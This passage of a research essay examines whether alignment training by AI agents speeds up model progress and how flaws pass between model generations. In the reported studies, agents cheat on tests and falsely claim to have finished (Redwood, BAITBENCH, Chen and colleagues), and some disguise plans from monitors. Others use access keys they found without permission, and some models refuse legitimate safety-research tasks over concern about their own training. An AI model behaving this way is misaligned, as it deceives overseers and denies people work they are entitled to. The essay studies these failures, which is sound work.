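A capability gate is a pass or fail check that rejects a training method for its effect on general ability. This one rejected a model only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its score lay below the whole interval for the untrained model. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions, the interval extends in each direction by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

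Suppose a model answers 70% of 200 IFEval prompts correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 76%. If alignment training cuts its score to 60%, the new interval is about 53% to 67%. The model still passes because the two intervals overlap. It would fail only if its score dropped by more than about 13 points.

Chen and colleagues put the limit at roughly 11 to 13 points across their tests, and say that passing the gate rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. Scores vary by chance, so in this example the gate would detect a true loss of 10 points less than a quarter of the time. They kept the samples small because they had to run all three tests on every submitted model. Detecting a 3-point drop with the same rule would take around 4,000 prompts.

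Both models answer the same prompts, so the evaluator could detect more real changes with the same data by comparing their answers prompt by prompt. Suppose the score falls by 10 points because 30 answers go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right. If training had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would happen less than once in 400 tries.

### Evidence from related skills

Very little work seems to compare one model's research before and after alignment training. The essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* addresses the related question of which training stage produces the best thinker. Its author knew of no evaluation that compared checkpoints on open-ended thinking. The essay suggests that reinforcement learning with automatic checks may narrow a model's ideas and discourage it from admitting uncertainty. If so, some alignment training would be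 repairing damage done by other parts of post-training.

The closest experiment, in *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), is about coding. It trained two Qwen models on tasks in which a simulated user clarified a request, changed the requirements or reported a bug. The 27-billion-parameter model's success rate on programming problems that unfolded over a conversation rose from 37.2% to 50.6%. Its average over the conversational and ordinary versions rose from 49.1% to 55.7%, so if that average weights both versions equally, its score on ordinary problems stayed at about 61%. The larger model apparently learned to use guidance better but didn't become a better programmer. The 4-billion-parameter model improved on both versions.

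Using guidance well can matter a great deal in research. In another experiment by the same team, an agent tried to build a difficult benchmark out of bugs that quietly spoil a training run. After five rounds, its tasks were still too easy. The researchers then split the run into two branches and gave one of them three instructions for constructing the tasks. A solver (a model attempting the tasks) scored 64 on the best version from that branch, compared with 88 on the best version from the branch without help. This was a single split, but it suggests that a training recipe that weakens instruction-following could harm a research agent's work more than a 10-point drop on IFEval would indicate.

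### Why good conduct may be part of research ability

Better conduct would help most in long projects whose results are hard to check. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that on such projects Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the hardest parts and then claimed to have finished. Runs in which the model cheated accomplished less but looked more successful. A second copy of the model could review the work, but it sometimes missed the problems when the write-up was persuasive.

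The post treats this as a failure to make full use of abilities the models already have. When asked directly whether it had followed all its instructions, a model typically admitted at once that it had not. Training might therefore bring out honest reports with fairly little effort. The account rests mainly on one person's experience with unusually difficult tasks, but OpenAI has described similar behaviour. According to R&D World, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

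Agents cheat often enough that training them not to could greatly increase their useful output. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts, such as near-copies of test examples in the training data. Judges classed 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. If all of those were worthless and honest attempts always succeeded, eliminating the cheating would multiply useful output by about 2.3. The real gain would be smaller, because honest attempts also fail and ordinary tasks have fewer such shortcuts.

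It is unclear how much of that gain requires training, since alignment training adds little where an instruction in the prompt is enough. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that stressed valid results cut the cheating rate by only about 6 points, but Li and colleagues found that their agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly ruled it out. The planted shortcuts may explain the difference, since an agent can use leaked data without recognising the leak.

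Cheating can also spoil training meant to make a model more capable. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked both the reward small models received during reinforcement learning and whether they had really solved the task. When cheating set in, true performance stopped rising in two models and fell in two others. The timing alone doesn't show that cheating was the cause, but there is a simple explanation. Once a shortcut earns full reward, the honest solution earns nothing extra, so training doesn't favor it.

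Some alignment researchers have long expected safety to make AI less capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that this looks increasingly unlikely, citing a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers in which about 65% disagreed that alignment research and advancing capability are mutually exclusive. The survey only measures opinion, but the findings on cheating give some support to the idea that good conduct and useful work go together.

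### Why narrow fixes may add little

Much of alignment training has no obvious connection to research. Learning to resist jailbreaks or protect personal information won't help an agent choose a learning rate. Training it not to hack rewards, deceive or hide its uncertainty is more relevant, but even this teaches it little about how to run experiments.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a model trained on documents about aligned AI with one trained on documents about misaligned AI and one trained on neither. The three didn't differ significantly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, or on programming contest problems. This is good evidence that such training doesn't affect basic skills. It is weaker evidence about research ability, because a short problem with a checkable answer gives a model few chances to hide a failure.

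Alignment training can also make a model less willing to do the work. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused tasks relevant to safety research. The reasons they gave included concern about being involved in their own training. A successor that refuses to help train the next model would weaken the loop, however skilled it was. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying an AI's drive to score well so that it has less reason to cheat, but warns that the AI might then "try less hard", which would be a milder version of the same problem.

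Even where better conduct helps, a company can fix each fault only once, and may do so soon. The Redwood Research post gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour it described would be greatly reduced within a year. Companies have commercial reasons to fix such faults anyway, so an automated researcher contributes only the improvement that people would not have achieved without it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because alignment training could greatly increase how much of a model's ability turns into usable results while adding almost nothing to the ability itself.

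### An experiment that would settle it

A company could test this by starting every arm of an experiment from the same checkpoint and putting all the models through the same later reinforcement learning. It would need five arms:

| Arm | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe without the alignment data | The baseline |
| Standard recipe plus an agent's alignment data | The total effect |
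| Standard recipe plus the same amount of neutral data | Whether any extra training would have helped |
| Standard recipe plus alignment data designed by people | Whether the agent adds anything |
| Baseline model with a strict prompt and an AI reviewer | Whether training is needed |

The experiment should train several models in each trained arm, because two runs on the same data can turn out differently. Each model would then act as a research agent that tries to improve the post-training of small target models. Apart from the prompt and reviewer under test, every arm would have the same tools. Some tasks should provide no running score, and others should include human advice partway through.

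The main measure would be progress on hidden tests within a fixed budget for model calls and computing. Cheating has to count as failure, because it can dominate the result. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, according to Transformer, and on that basis it estimated that the model could complete 11.3-hour tasks half the time. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, The Decoder reports. METR considered neither figure reliable.

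People would also have to check a sample of the work. Li and colleagues asked eight models to find the exact commands that research agents had used to cheat. The best scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheating and false alarms. The typical transcript had 264 commands, only one of which was a cheat. Repeating some tasks with a person checking every claim would help separate conduct from ability. If close supervision removed the difference between the arms, the training had probably improved the model's conduct more than its skill.

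One round would show whether the successor is a better researcher, but measuring the loop gain requires a second round. Suppose the agent's alignment data makes a model 10% more productive than a baseline model. In the second round, both models would design alignment data for fresh copies of the original checkpoint. The loop gain would be 1 if the copies trained on the better researcher's data were 10% more productive than the other copies, and 0.1 if they were only 1% more productive.

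How large the difference must be to matter depends on how much the rest of AI research contributes to the loop gain. If the rest contributes 0.6, close to the economists' current estimate for the whole loop, alignment would have to contribute another 0.4 to reach 1, which corresponds to a 4% difference in the second round. If the rest contributes 0.95, a 0.5% difference would be enough.

Small differences would be very expensive to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ when results typically vary by $\sigma$ from run to run, each arm needs about this many runs:

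$$n \approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If $\sigma$ is 30% of average productivity, detecting a 10% difference takes about 140 runs per arm, a 4% difference about 880, and a half-percent difference about 56,000. Variation between models trained on the same data would increase these numbers. At ten processor-hours each, as in PostTrainBench, 140 runs would use about 1,400 processor-hours, slightly less than each agent received in RSI Arena. A company could therefore test whether alignment recipes might sustain the loop alone, but it could not realistically detect a contribution of 0.05 this way.

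## What has been observed inside AI companies

Nobody seems to have published an experiment like that. Companies have released figures about their own work, and in 2026 those figures began to show faster progress. But they cover everything a company does to build a model, of which alignment training is a small part, so connecting them to the loop takes some inference.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

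The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited METR to look at its internal data and that METR took no payment. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, staff numbers and use of AI.

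METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

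The estimate rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is a poor yardstick over several years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The index gets round this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It puts models and benchmarks on one scale, and according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, it works even when most models have taken only some of the tests. In its usual form, the theory gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

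$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry curve again, with a benchmark in place of the rival answer. If $a$ is 0.2, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a model 10 points better scores 88%. On a benchmark 30 points easier, the same two models would score 99.8% and 99.97%, so that benchmark would hardly help to tell them apart. Statisticians fit all the values of $C$, $D$ and $a$ together so that they match the known scores as closely as possible.

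METR then compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rise was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though other ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A pseudonymous commenter, dprkay, redrew METR's graph and put the recent slope at about 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). With METR's ratio of 1.9, that implies a slope of about 15 points a year before October 2025.

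The ratio drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the pooled figure the less trustworthy of the two.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

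With only a handful of models, the data can fit several explanations. The released models alone are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026 and no other change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out, because their scores kept climbing faster than the old trend. But dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches the data quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a steeper slope, unlike a one-time jump, would keep widening the gap over the old trend.

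The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more basic challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the public index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later. This could also explain the pooled figure of 1.4, since a combined trend that had already sped up in 2024 would show a smaller change in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the idea some support. Epoch found that three of the four capability measures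 it studied had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models.

METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. So people may have started the faster pace and AI may now be sustaining it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its former pace without AI's help.

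Reasoning training is a form of post-training. If nostalgebraist is right, the data are good evidence that one new recipe can double a company's rate of progress, but people came up with that recipe.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions. Outsiders can argue about the 1.9, as the commenters did, but they have almost no evidence to check the 80% against. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for that figure were redacted. METR also found no bottlenecks that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI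 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Reading the missing pages might not settle much. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

One indirect check is to ask how much AI would have to help researchers for METR's conclusion to hold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her calculation goes like this:

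1. Capability grows through better software and through more training compute. If each supplies half the growth and compute keeps its old pace, software progress must triple for the total to double. If software supplies two thirds, it must speed up 2.5 times. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Software progress needs both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast.
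3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the speed-up must be larger still, perhaps 10 times.

A tenfold speed-up would require each researcher to get ten days of work done every day, which is far more than hiring ten times as many people would achieve. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times with the company's internal models, and Cotra finds the match with her own calculation surprisingly good. This is weak confirmation, because her calculation assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

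### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for his company's code in April, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

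The share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. In an earlier dispute over a claim that AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the figure at about 50% for merged code and closer to 90% when single-use scripts were included.

The amount of code is an even weaker guide to research progress. An agent may use more lines than a person for the same job, or write tools that nobody would have bothered to make by hand. Researchers also spend much of their time reading, planning, talking and waiting for experiments. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and METR (2026) warned in July that code output is hard to translate into research productivity.

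Kwa (2026) estimates how much an eightfold increase in code raises researchers' productivity, in a note that some colleagues at METR disagree with. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half, a standard economic model implies that they become $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8, times as productive. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes than the model assumes. It changes more if AI code is wordier. If AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough estimate from an earlier METR trial, the true increase in code is 4.4 times and researchers become around 2 times as productive. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times.

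That is well below the speed-up Cotra's argument requires. Putting 2.5 through the first two steps of her calculation makes overall progress about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, not twice as fast. Kwa was writing about the second quarter of 2026 and counted only help with coding, so both could be right if newer models help much more, or help with more than code. Otherwise, AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR guesses.

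In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that working with Mythos Preview made them four times as productive as working with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain is somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it "very unlikely" that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast. In the system card for Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic said that AI's effect was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace.

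Before each release, Anthropic also gives its new model a task closer to research, which is to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading much into the 52-fold figure, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is more reliable, and it shows very fast improvement at a task with a fixed goal and a clear score.

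A model's choice of what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

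### Faster pre-training at OpenAI

OpenAI's evidence concerns a different stage of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a record of how well the company's base models predict text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he wants developers to adopt the measure, called log-perplexity, as a shared basis for safety standards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For every token in a text, take the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the token that really came next, then average the negative logarithms:

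$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Lower scores are better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these scores, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

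OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. For a model starting at a loss of 0.80, a year at the old pace would raise the typical probability it gives the correct next token from 45% to 46%, and a year at the new pace would raise it to almost 53%.

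*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the measure's weaknesses. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could make early progress look slower than it was, but it happened too early to explain a break in 2026. The test set is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Raschka would like to see the scores plotted against training compute, which would help show whether OpenAI found better methods or just used more chips.

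OpenAI measures these scores on base models, before any post-training, so a better fix for flattery could lower them only indirectly, by producing an agent that is better at research and then improves pre-training. If the acceleration at OpenAI is real, most of it therefore probably has nothing to do with alignment recipes.

The flat part of the curve may be more relevant to the loop than the steep part. Mowshowitz observes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. This bears on the worry that post-training soon reaches a ceiling set by pre-training. If there is such a ceiling, it was high enough to allow almost three years of rapid progress. The record covers only code, so base models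 could have improved in ways it doesn't show.

### Production use and experiments

Some models already do work that reaches their successors. The table separates this from experiments whose results stayed in the laboratory.

| What the model did | Reported by | Where the result went |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote scenarios and answers for alignment training | Kutasov and colleagues | Released models: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 trained on data of this kind |
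| Wrote ideal answers for fine-tuning | OpenAI | OpenAI's regular post-training |
| Found the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs | Anthropic | Anthropic's live training systems |
| Invented a way to learn from unreliable labels | Wen and colleagues | A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with no clear gain |
| Built alignment data for a stronger model | Chen and colleagues | An experimental copy of Claude Opus 4.8 |

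People set the task in all three production cases, but the crash shows how useful a model can still be. A routine upgrade had caused it, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time and had a confirmed fix in about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days. The fix restored a training run but did not change its training recipe.

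Models also grade their successors, as Claude models do in Anthropic's Petri audits. People may change the training in response to these grades, but the grades are not used in the training directly.

There is much less public evidence of agents designing the reward signal, the practice environments or the whole training recipe for a released model. Chen and colleagues' agents did this work in the laboratory, and it is the kind most likely to contribute to a loop in which each model improves its successor's alignment training. Companies may well do more of it than they disclose, because a good recipe is the sort of information that Anthropic kept out of METR's assessment.

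### How much of the acceleration could come from alignment work

Automated alignment work could be contributing to the faster pace by making AI agents behave better. Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier. On the most open-ended coding problems, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude. Claude may need less correction because it is better at following instructions and admitting mistakes, or because it has become a better programmer. Anthropic's figures don't separate these explanations or show who designed the training behind the improvement.

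As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Honest agents would be more valuable in such a company, because people there spend scarce attention on each false claim of success.

Neither the index nor the loss record measures honesty or flattery, so they provide no evidence about whether successors are becoming more trustworthy. Anthropic's scores could have risen 1.9 times as fast while its models' behavior improved, stayed the same or got slightly worse with each generation.

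A modest contribution to capability would be just as hard to detect. Suppose Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, AI caused 80% of the increase, and a tenth of AI's share came from automated work on alignment recipes. Without that work, the pace would be 1.92 times the old one instead of 2, a difference far too small to detect in an estimate whose confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

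## How flaws could pass from one generation to the next

An agent could pass a flaw to its successor by optimising a measure that doesn't capture what people wanted, by writing training data that carries its own habits, or by deliberately distorting its work. Researchers have caught agents gaming their measures and have seen traits pass from one model to another through data. None of the experiments described so far caught an agent slanting a successor's training to serve its own aims, so the case for that danger is still theoretical.

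### Gaming the measure

After each run of the August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues had a monitoring model read every agent's full record, including its reasoning, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review each suspicious case. The review confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent trained the same model again in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent used training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to hide this from the monitor. In eight, the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Some cases belong to more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, and none was the method the study reported for any fault.

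Reporting the best score from several repeated runs does the successor little harm. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten repeats will be about 3 points too high on average, and the company adopts a recipe slightly worse than it looks. Copying a benchmark's format is more dangerous, because the score can rise while the fault stays in the model. The company would then think it had fixed the fault and stop looking for it.

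The 39 are only the cases that the monitor caught. It probably missed some, since no model in Li and colleagues' test came close to perfect at spotting cheating by research agents. If it caught half, the true rate is nearer 5%. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to escape detection, and worry that an agent more intent on its score might tamper with the scoring itself.

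Rank and colleagues saw blunter cheating on PostTrainBench, where agents sometimes trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or used access keys they found to generate data from a paid model without permission. That data can pass the paid model's habits on to the successor, and nobody would have a record of where they came from.

An agent can do damage without breaking any rules. In RSI Arena, one agent's model rose in people's ratings but also became more helpful with harmful requests.

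### Traits that travel through data

When a flattering model writes training answers, the flattery is there on the page, and a careful reviewer could find it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also travel through data that shows no sign of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it on open models:

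1. A system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) tells a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student, which starts as the same model but never sees the prompt about cats, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

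The student often names cats more than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Another group has since found it in Google's Gemma 3.

The likely explanation is that the teacher's fondness for cats slightly changes which digits it picks. At a few places in the lists, the teacher and the student would choose different digits, and the effect disappears if researchers leave those places out of the training. Training the student to match the teacher's digits changes its weights slightly, and that change happens to make the student fond of cats too.

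Nief and colleagues argue that this depends on a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a model's weights $W_0$ and trains only a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be. The effect first grows with the rank and then shrinks. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. Afterward, it mentioned them in 9% of answers at rank 4, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights in the ordinary way.

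The effect also depends on the prompt. The 50% rate comes from a test with the same system prompt as in training, and the rate was 13% without a system prompt. Nief and colleagues removed most of the effect by switching off the correction at one word of the prompt, the model's own name. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

Subliminal learning is real but easy to disrupt, at least in open models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's hard to know whether the GPT results have the same cause. The student in these experiments also starts as a copy of the teacher, whereas a company may build a successor on a newly pre-trained model. But these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and their limits may not apply to the DPO experiment described earlier, in which a teacher's excessive agreement spread through preference pairs on neutral subjects.

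When AI agents train their successors, flaws that a reader could see in the training data are probably a bigger concern than hidden ones. Companies already train on answers that their models wrote, and no reviewer reads all of them.

### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited trait

A trait that enters through fine-tuning data then has to survive reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats this like a problem in population genetics. Whether a behaviour spreads depends on how common it is after fine-tuning and on whether the model's answers that show it score better than its other answers to the same prompt. The developers could measure both before reinforcement learning began, using a few dozen groups of scored answers, and found that the two together predicted the behaviour's later course better than its starting frequency alone.

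Suppose a behaviour appears in a share $\pi$ of answers and training multiplies its weight relative to the alternatives by $e^{G}$. Its new share is

$$\frac{\pi e^{G}}{\pi e^{G} + 1 - \pi}$$

A behaviour that appears in 2% of answers rises to 29% if $G$ is 3, stays at 2% if $G$ is 0 and falls to 0.1% if $G$ is −3. An inherited flaw can therefore become common or nearly vanish, depending on a reward signal that an agent may have designed.

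A habit can even spread when nothing about it earns the reward. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct ones sound overconfident, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. Overall, half of the answers sound overconfident. If training favours only correct answers, the overconfident share moves towards 60%, although the grader checked nothing except correctness. Biologists describe this with the Price equation:

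$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here, $z$ is the trait, $w$ is how strongly training favours an answer, and bars mark averages. The first term is the change due to selection, which in the example is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, a rise of 10 percentage points. The second term covers changes in the trait as it is copied.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features of a model's internal activity during reinforcement learning on school mathematics. To isolate selection, the researchers held each answer's trait score fixed and trained for 20 steps. The direction in which a feature moved was associated with whether it initially correlated with correct answers, though the size of the change varied. This was a short run on easy problems, but it shows how an agent could train a successor to have a habit that neither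 the agent nor the company had thought about.

### Training that breeds reward-seeking

A habit of working out what the grader rewards helps a model score well in almost any training task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model act the same way when the grader rewards what the developers intended.

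Researchers from Apollo Research (a company that tests AI for deceptive behaviour) and OpenAI separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what a model believed about each. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

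The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 for capability, with no safety training. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the models also favoured the grader more as training went on, while their choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

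Training that rewarded cheating on tests had a similar effect on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The model shifted its behaviour towards whatever it thought the grader wanted by 33 points on average before the training and by 86 points after it.

It isn't clear how general the o3 result is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The effect in o3 might depend on a longer or more varied training run, or on something particular to o3.

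Theory gives some reason to suspect that varied training environments favor reward-seeking. Guessing what the grader will reward gets practice in every environment, while a trick that works in only one out of a hundred gets little. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is diverse enough. Arguments like this need testing on real training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common.

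Suppose a company rewards an agent for how well its successor scores on an alignment audit. A reward-seeking agent would look for whatever data raises the score, and data that makes the successor better at recognising what auditors want might be effective. The agent would then pass on its own flaw while raising the audit score, without needing any ill will. Further alignment training might not help much because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, it could teach a reward-seeker what graders reward in that setting without changing the model's goal.

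No experiment has shown this happening across generations, but the o3 checkpoints show that the flaw can be hard to spot even by reading a model's reasoning. On tests designed to bring it out, the checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please them in 39–42%.

### Deliberate distortion and honest error

An agent that wanted its successor to share some goal could write slanted training examples, or build a test that misses the relevant behaviour. The closest recorded cases are the eight attempts to disguise a banned plan in the August study. Those agents meant to mislead a reviewer, but they did it to get a better score.

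Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they describe a chain in which Agent 0 helps to show that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. Every link depends on some tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. These include deciding what a good test result implies about behaviour outside the test, and adding up pieces of evidence that share assumptions.

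Combining evidence can lead to a wrong conclusion even when each piece is correct. Suppose each of five audits has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. All five will miss it about 0.03% of the time if the misses are independent, but 20% of the time if they all come from the same blind spot. In the second case, a safety report that assumed independence would understate the risk more than 600-fold, and a reviewer who checked each audit separately would find nothing wrong.

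People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an agent's mistakes to be harder to find. Agents are trained on human approval, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that nobody would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file scheming_test.py, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. In physics, later experiments usually expose a wrong idea, but a company that wrongly trusts its next model may find out only after deploying it.

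The failures recorded so far are cruder than the ones this argument predicts. On coding tasks with no honest solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but they are extrapolating to harder tasks and more capable agents.

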